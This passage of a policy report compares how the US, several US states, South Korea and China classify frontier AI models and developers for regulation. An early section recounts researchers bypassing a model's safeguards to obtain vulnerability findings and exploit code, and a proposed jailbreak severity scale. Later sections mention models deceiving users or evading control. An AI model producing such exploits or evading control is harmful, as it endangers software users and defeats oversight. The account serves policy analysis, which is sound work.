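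The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to specific Chinese buyers. This letter covered every foreign national, which was unprecedented.

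Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the department relied on. One was a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that run an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern behind it.

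The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

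If that is right, the demonstrated ability did not distinguish Fable 5 from models that stayed on sale. The government could still reasonably have worried about what else the method might unlock. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour at once. The disagreement is partly about whether to classify a product by its underlying model or by what an ordinary user can get from it. Both products were dangerous by the first standard, but Fable 5 may not have been by the second.

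On 26 June, Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed off the market. The decision makes more sense as a way of sorting users than of sorting products by danger, because officials could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that over 100 companies and agencies were approved. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

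Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

Anthropic began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could help a government decide when a failed safeguard justifies withdrawing a model, which the June letter did not explain.

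### Whether access to a model is an export

The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of technology stretches the term considerably. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had itself said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

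The Commerce Department might reply that access can amount to a transfer through distillation, in which a company asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But while the export rules count some releases to foreigners inside the United States as exports, they exclude releases of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, there is no reason to treat distillation differently.

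The export category in the Biden rule of January 2025 would have given the Commerce Department a clearer basis for controlling model weights. The Trump administration had abandoned it, and it would not have covered access to a model anyway. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked how the department had chosen its targets, whether other models had the same capability, and whether officials had judged them all by the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, S&P Global (2026) reported.

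### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced similar restrictions without receiving a letter. On 26 June it announced three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, and limited all three to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the group included around 20 companies, each approved by the government. The administration wanted intelligence agencies to find threats before hostile governments and criminals got the technology, according to a report cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

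Capability alone does not explain which versions OpenAI held back. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as comparable in performance to GPT-5.5, an earlier model, at half the price, and Luna as the cheapest of the three. Even Sol, the strongest, did not reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and parts of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The administration may have had better evidence. It may also have found it simpler to hold back a whole product line than to decide which version was dangerous.

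OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and ordinary users. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

### The dispute over licensing in practice

A licence is permission that a company must have before it acts. The framework does not meet that definition, because a company may decline to take part. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the letter to Anthropic showed other developers what the government could do to a company that resisted. Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto licensing regime, and Adam Thierer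 of the free-market R Street Institute used similar words in comments to Semafor.

In July a White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 launch, where officials approved individual customers and then the general release. The critics seem to be right about the few companies that build the most advanced closed models, but they are not right about the industry as a whole, since a company with a weaker or open model apparently doesn't need permission.

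Critics also object that the test is secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to review its model. She points out that the thresholds in export rules, such as encryption key length, have long been public, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The government could likewise publish a compute or capability screen and keep the detailed tests classified.

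The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay out of the class. The tasks might also reveal which attacks American agencies can carry out or fear most. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. But the government could still publish which kinds of capability count, how long a review can last, and what happens when the 30 days run out. If a public screen sent a few harmless models for testing, it would delay them only briefly.

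Another criticism concerns the NSA Director's role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as letting the Director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order clearly lets the Director set the standard, but it is less clear about whether the Director also judges models against it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final say. These centres already work for the Defense Department and do not depend on money from AI developers. The proposal would add time to a 30-day review, but it would allow a check on the NSA without making the test public.

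The choice of trusted partners has no published criteria either. A bank or software company chosen as a partner gets the newest models before its competitors, which gives it an advantage. The Center for American Progress gives a more alarming example, in which the government grants one political party early access before an election and refuses it to the other. Open-source companies had little part in previewing the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), and some told Fortune (2026) that they feared the government would come to favor closed models from large companies.

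The administration's approach has the advantage of speed. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released its models and reversed itself within three weeks, while Congress would need far longer to change a threshold in a statute. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process. A law could give officials emergency power and still require them to state their reasons and answer to a court.

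### "Super Intelligence" and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", a term that now covers both junk-mail filters and GPT-5.6. The order created no new class of AI because, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), it did not change the legal definition.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with the president the same day, is a set of voluntary commitments that appears to classify companies rather than models. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. These commitments do not depend on a compute figure or a test score, so they may cover developers such as Nvidia, whose open models the August framework leaves out. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls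 are still to come and could limit the commitments to particular models.

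## Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed a law on the most capable models, but three states have. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold used in Biden's 2023 order. All three put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used other definitions.

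### How SB 1047 defined a covered model

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of "covered models" to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The version the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the second condition was meant to keep the bill from becoming outdated as training methods improved.

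Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text dropped the performance test. To be covered, a model had to both use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud-computing prices.

Suppose one developer trains a capable model cheaply, while another spends a great deal on a model that turns out weak because its training data is poor:

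| Model | Compute | Cost | May 2024 text ("or") | Final text ("and") |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Cheap and capable | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million | Covered, by expected performance | Not covered |
| Costly and weak | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | Covered, by compute | Covered |
| The same weak model, after computing prices fall by 60% | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | Covered, by compute | Not covered |

The earlier "or" covered both models, including a weak one that probably didn't need regulating. The final text would have covered the weak model but not the capable one. Once computing became cheap enough to bring the weak model's training cost below $100 million, the "and" would have exempted it too, along with any strong model trained at the same price. The cost condition made no difference in 2024, because any training run above 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency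 could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

Under the final text, further training of a covered model would also have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The EU's one-third rule sets a threshold close to California's when the original model took 10^26 operations to train, but one ten times higher, at 3 × 10^26, when the original took 9 × 10^26.

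### The governor's objection

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

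The first objection is an argument for classifying models by capability, and the second for classifying systems by use. The first is a fairer criticism of the final text than of the May version, which could have covered a small model with strong general performance. But neither version would have reliably covered a small model that was good only at something dangerous, since the benchmarks in the May version measured general performance.

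### California's SB 53

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and had no performance test. His first objection to SB 1047 therefore applies to SB 53 as well. The legislature conceded in the law's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law. The main change from SB 1047 was in companies' duties, which under SB 53 are mostly to publish and report information. Covering a harmless model by mistake therefore burdens its developer less than it would have under SB 1047.

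Under SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It therefore doesn't cover a model that only designs viruses, even if training that model took more compute than the threshold.

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification by the developer. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have a frontier model:

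8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

If the developer had instead used the 3 × 10^25 operations to generate training data with an older model, it would be less clear whether they count, because SB 53 does not mention synthetic data generation, which the EU counts. A firm becomes a "frontier developer" under SB 53 only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a small company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model takes on no duties.

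Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

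A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and handles risks from models it uses internally. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

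SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The state selects companies by compute and revenue rather than by this definition, and each large developer then sets its own thresholds for which of its models have dangerous capabilities. Two companies could therefore classify equally dangerous models differently and both comply with the law.

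### The yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The legislature would have to pass any change. The department accepted public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

The number of covered models is one reason to raise the threshold. No model on the market exceeded 10^26 operations when Biden's order introduced the figure. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. She cites a projection by the research organisation Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Two hundred models would hardly be the frontier, although some of the older ones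 might still be dangerous.

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would track harm more closely than a compute threshold, but it fits poorly with the criteria California's reviewers must consider. Where possible, they must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply. A compute threshold is simpler and easier for developers to check before training. The reviewers must also align with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

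### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally had a narrower main definition than SB 53, but it also covered some distilled models. The New York State Senate's text required both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, which means training on its answers, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A model distilled from a frontier model for $6 million would have been covered even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

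Amendments in March 2026 replaced this definition with California's. The change widened the class of covered models by removing the cost condition and narrowed it by removing the distillation clause. New York lost a safeguard against small models that acquire abilities from large ones, but it gained a definition that developers already had to apply in California.

Illinois copied this definition and revenue threshold into SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act requires more of developers than California's law does. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the audit requirement as the first in a US state AI law.

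| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's records from before final passage also requires the state to publish a list of the developers that have filed. The list would name companies but not their models. It would show outsiders which companies put themselves in the upper tier, which they still cannot find out in the EU.

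### Bills to override the states

Pritzker complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Many in Congress would rather block state AI laws, and in November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to prevent their enforcement (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

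A bipartisan attempt followed in June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would presumably have suspended the three frontier laws, since they concern development. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

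In July, Obernolte introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts developers by revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI. A licensed outside organisation would assess how well each very large developer manages catastrophic risk.

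Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires them to consider better algorithms, although these are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If officials found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, they would have to ask Congress for a new law.

Congress does not appear close to overriding the state laws. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) described more willingness to regulate but no quick way forward. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), published on 7 December, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but considers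 a federal standard possible. The New York and Illinois laws will therefore very probably take effect on 1 January as planned.

### Classifying the developer

The state laws use a revenue threshold to classify companies, but only those that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the law should focus on large developers and give much less weight to particular models or uses. Its sample rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development aimed at AI with broad, human-like abilities.

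Their first example against model thresholds is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed. It outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming but almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to cover it. Reasoning models also do better with more computing power to work through a question, which a training threshold does not measure.

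Ball and Ramakrishnan add that nobody has settled how to count training compute. It is unclear whether the total includes work wasted when a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, or all the later computation of a model that keeps learning after release. States with identical definitions might count these differently, so a model could be covered in New York but not in Illinois.

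If laws classified models by dangerous capabilities instead, a developer might avoid regulation by not looking for those capabilities. Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have one model that is good at acting on its own and a much weaker one that knows about biological weapons, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone.

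They argue that classifying models by use does not solve these problems. A customer usually cannot tell whether a model has learned to deceive people, and may be the one it deceives. Use-based rules can also cover many ordinary activities. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

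Companies change more slowly than models. The paper compares AI developers with banks. Regulators often supervise banks as institutions because financial products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky. A regulator could require an AI developer to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, without deciding when a modified model becomes a new one.

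SB 53 goes part of the way. Its framework covers security, governance and internal use across the company, although a model's training compute still triggers the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested, less than three months before Newsom signed it, that a combination of this kind could be a sensible intermediate step. The choice between revenue and spending matters too, as four invented developers show:

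| Developer | SB 53 | Carnegie sample rule | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI and has a model above 10^26 | Lower tier | Covered | Below the "large" tier |
| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue that has spent $150 million on one model above 10^26 | Upper tier | Not covered | Below the "large" tier |
| Firm of 30 people with a $20 million model, below 10^26, that could help someone make a pathogen | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
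| Company that spends $1.5 billion a year on general-purpose AI but has only weak, harmless models below 10^26 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

Spending seems a better measure than revenue of whether a company is working at the frontier. The start-up in the first row might have the world's strongest model, and its investors could afford a safety framework, but California would require it to meet only the basic duties, such as the short report. Requiring revenue as well as spending, as the FRONTIER Act does, leaves the same gap.

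Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss small firms with dangerous models if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the most advanced models would bring risks of their own. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had dangerous models, a second set of company rules might cover them. If there were too many for that, governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to the wider problem.

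This is a serious gap, and Newsom saw much the same one in SB 1047. A rule based on capability would in principle cover the small firm, but someone would have to test its model, and the firm would have little reason to volunteer it for testing.

Regulating a large company whose models are harmless is less troubling. The company would have to make disclosures that protected nobody, but it could afford them if it spent $1.5 billion a year, and its next model might not be harmless. The burden would be harder to justify if coverage brought constant inspections and operating licences like those for nuclear power plants, which the paper mentions as the strictest possibility without endorsing it. A large company might also try to avoid coverage by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one,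 and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue together for this purpose.

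## Use and capability combined in South Korea and China

South Korea and China both consider what an AI system is for and how capable it is, but combine them differently. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has one tier for sensitive uses and another for systems that took a very large amount of compute to train. A system can fall into either tier or both. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding, calls for a single risk grade based on an application's setting, its level of intelligence and how widely people use it. China's binding rules depend mainly on whether a service is open to the public.

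### High-impact AI in South Korea

South Korea's use tier covers "high-impact AI". CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the Act by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the definition. The system must have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and its use must fall within one of these fields:

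- energy supply, drinking water production, and the management of nuclear materials and facilities;
- healthcare services and medical devices;
- analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests;
- evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as those for jobs and loans;
- major operations of vehicles and transport systems;
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as whether someone qualifies for a service;
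- assessment of pupils, up to secondary school;
- any other field with a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights that the government adds by decree.

The fields on South Korea's list resemble those on the EU's list of high-risk uses, but some are narrower. A system that marks university exams would be on the EU's list but apparently not on South Korea's. The Korean Act does not ban any uses. A tool that judges job applicants by the emotions on their faces is illegal in the EU but would probably count as high-impact in South Korea.

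South Korea's definition of the tier includes the size of a system's effect, so working in a listed field is not enough to qualify. Software that reminds patients of their appointments, for example, belongs to healthcare but is unlikely to endanger anyone, so it should stay outside the tier. The EU reaches a similar result through an exemption that the provider has to justify.

Under Article 33, a company must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and it may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. This gives a cautious company more certainty than the EU's self-assessment does. But a company that wrongly decides its AI is not high-impact has no reason to ask.

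### Unclear cases

Ten months after the Act took effect, companies were still unsure which systems the tier covered. At a November seminar, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described several unclear cases (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

A company that builds AI for itself might claim that the Act does not bind it. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the Act binds developers, which develop and provide AI, and deployers, which provide products or services using a developer's AI. A bank that builds its own loan-screening system provides its customers with loans, not AI. Kang warned that such a bank could therefore claim to be neither a developer nor a deployer, and might not tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Applicants would then be less able to challenge the result. If the bank had bought the same system, at least its supplier would clearly have been a developer.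 Kang said the law should rule out the bank's reading, but did not say that in-house systems are exempt.

The phrase "such as" in the clause on jobs and loans also makes it unclear whether the clause covers setting insurance premiums, trading shares automatically for customers, or personnel decisions other than hiring. The EU's list expressly includes pricing life and health insurance for individuals, and decisions on promotion and dismissal. The Korean wording can cover uses that legislators did not foresee, but companies find it harder to predict what it covers.

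Human involvement doesn't settle whether a service is high-impact either. If an employee consults an AI score before deciding on a loan, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the decision. Kang said some companies were considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers but aren't high-impact. Such a group might protect people in unclear cases, but each company would define it for itself.

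Amendments to the Act have not resolved these questions. The amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 dealt with matters such as public procurement and support for people who have difficulty using AI. Industry was still raising the criteria for high-impact AI as an issue at the time, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

### South Korea's compute tier

The other tier covers "high-performance AI". The draft enforcement decree sets the threshold at a cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. California, New York and Illinois use practically the same figure. In December 2025, the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

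The decree's criteria also include how advanced a system's technology is and how seriously it threatens life, safety and basic rights, so a system that reaches 10^26 may still not be covered. These conditions could exclude a weak model that was trained with a lot of compute. They could also stop covering an old model that is still dangerous once better ones appear, as the British definition of frontier AI did.

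Some systems, such as Grok 3, should already meet the compute condition. The ministry does not appear to have named any system that meets all the conditions, perhaps because none does or because it sees no need to publish names.

The EU's safety duties for new models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not yet enforce them, and California's law took effect three weeks before South Korea's. This makes it hard to accept officials' claim that the tier was a world first, which Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

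### Duties and fines

The two tiers carry different duties:

| | High-impact AI | High-performance AI |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system in | A listed field and a potentially significant effect | Training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, with the decree's other conditions |
| Managing risk | A risk management plan | Identifying, assessing and reducing risks throughout the system's life, and responding to safety incidents |
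| Duties towards users | Telling them about the AI in advance, explaining results where technically possible, and a plan to protect them | Mainly indirect, through risk management |
| Oversight and records | Human supervision, and documents on the safety measures taken | Reporting the results to the ministry |

Companies with high-impact AI must also make an effort to assess its effects on fundamental rights before building it into a product. Because the rule requires only an effort, a company that produced a poor assessment might still comply.

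A system in both tiers has to meet both sets of duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. The two sets overlap little. A bank's customers need to know why the system refused them a loan, and the compute-tier duties do not give them that explanation. The high-impact duties focus on the loan decision and would not necessarily lead anyone to test whether the underlying model could help a hacker.

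The ministry rejected calls to suspend the Act's duties, but it is not imposing fines during a grace period that it promised would last at least a year, until late January 2027 or later. The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum for providers of general-purpose models. Min criticised the draft decree as weak in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, and the size of the fines supports that view. A fine would have little effect on a large developer, although the developer might still comply to protect its reputation or its relations with the ministry.

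### The three factors in China's framework

China's framework comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. The first version, issued in September 2024, included an idea similar to Korea's. According to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, it proposed that AI systems be put on record with the government if their computing and reasoning capacities reached a threshold, for which it gave no figure, or if they served specific industries.

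Version 2.0, issued on 15 September 2025, introduced a way to grade risks by three factors taken together:

- **Application scenario** is the setting and purpose of the AI. A system that dispatches ambulances can do more harm than one that answers questions about a museum's opening hours.
- **Level of intelligence** is how capable the system is and how far it acts on its own. A program that suggests a route to an ambulance driver ranks lower than one that drives the ambulance.
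- **Application scale** is how widely people use the system. A fault in software that serves one clinic affects fewer patients than the same fault in a national health service.

The result is one of five risk grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. These English terms come from *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

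The framework gives principles for combining the factors but no formula like the one in Canada's questionnaire, so an assessor has to judge whether a sensitive scenario with few users is riskier than an ordinary one with many. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, called the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The framework leaves regulators in each sector to adapt it, and a health regulator and a financial regulator might therefore weigh the number of users differently.

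The framework also creates no legal duties. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They cite rules on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect within about a year of the framework's first version. The regulator was more modest about the grades when it announced version 2.0, and spoke of "exploring" methods for them, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

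TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that it updates the risk categories and countermeasures but keeps the same basic approach. Version 3.0 puts more emphasis on grading risks and matching precautions to the grade, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

### Attempts to attach duties to the grades

No Chinese law appears to have made the grades binding. China dropped a comprehensive AI law from its legislative agenda in 2025. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but the clause does not establish a grading system. Two drafts from 2026 come closer to doing so.

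In January, TC260 published a draft practice guide, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). An organisation planning an AI application would list the application's risks, then choose one of the five grades based on the scenario, the level of intelligence and other relevant factors. It would also rate how well each company that builds, deploys or runs the application can manage AI safety, which the guide calls "maturity". Each company's maturity level would have to be at least as high as the application's grade.

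Suppose a hospital wants a diagnostic assistant and places it in the third grade. Its software supplier has reached maturity level 3, but the firm that will run the system has reached only level 2. To follow the guide, which is only advisory, the hospital would have to either replace that firm or get it to improve.

Other precautions in the draft depend on the system's task, not its grade. Developers test whether systems that control machines collide with things. They test whether systems that make important decisions can be explained and still work when someone tampers with the input. Operators repeat the safety tests every year and after a marked change in the scenario, the level of intelligence or the scale of use. If the safety design no longer works, they return to the planning stage. The guide does not list scale among the factors that set the original grade, but a service that gained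 millions of users might still need a new safety design.

In July, TC260 released a draft national standard on grading. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026), a company would identify an application's risks from its scenario, level of intelligence and task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously. The company would then assess how probable and severe those risks are. The overall grade would follow "the highest and strictest" level that applies.

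That rule seems to prevent small risks from offsetting a large one. An application with four low risks and one major risk would presumably be graded major. Canada's questionnaire allows such offsetting. The draft standard's three dimensions do not include scale, but the number of users would presumably affect how severe a failure could be.

The standard would be recommended, not mandatory. China Briefing notes that regulators often use recommended standards to judge whether companies comply with binding laws, and that state-owned companies may require their suppliers to follow them. Ignoring the standard would not in itself break the law, but a company that did so might lose contracts or find it harder to defend itself after an accident. The higher grades could later become a basis for licensing or stricter filing requirements.

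### Filing and registration in China

China's binding rules sort services by their audience and influence. Since March 2022, companies have had to file details of a recommendation algorithm with the government within ten working days of launch if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase covers services that could shape what people think or bring them together to act, such as a news feed or a video app. Later rules extended the duty to services that synthesise images, voices and text.

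The rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and file before launch. A company whose product calls a model that another company has already filed goes through a simpler registration with the local authorities. By the end of 2025, the government had registered more than 700 generative models, according to China Briefing, and algorithm filings of all kinds have passed 6,000. Firms that help with the paperwork reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for each generative AI filing.

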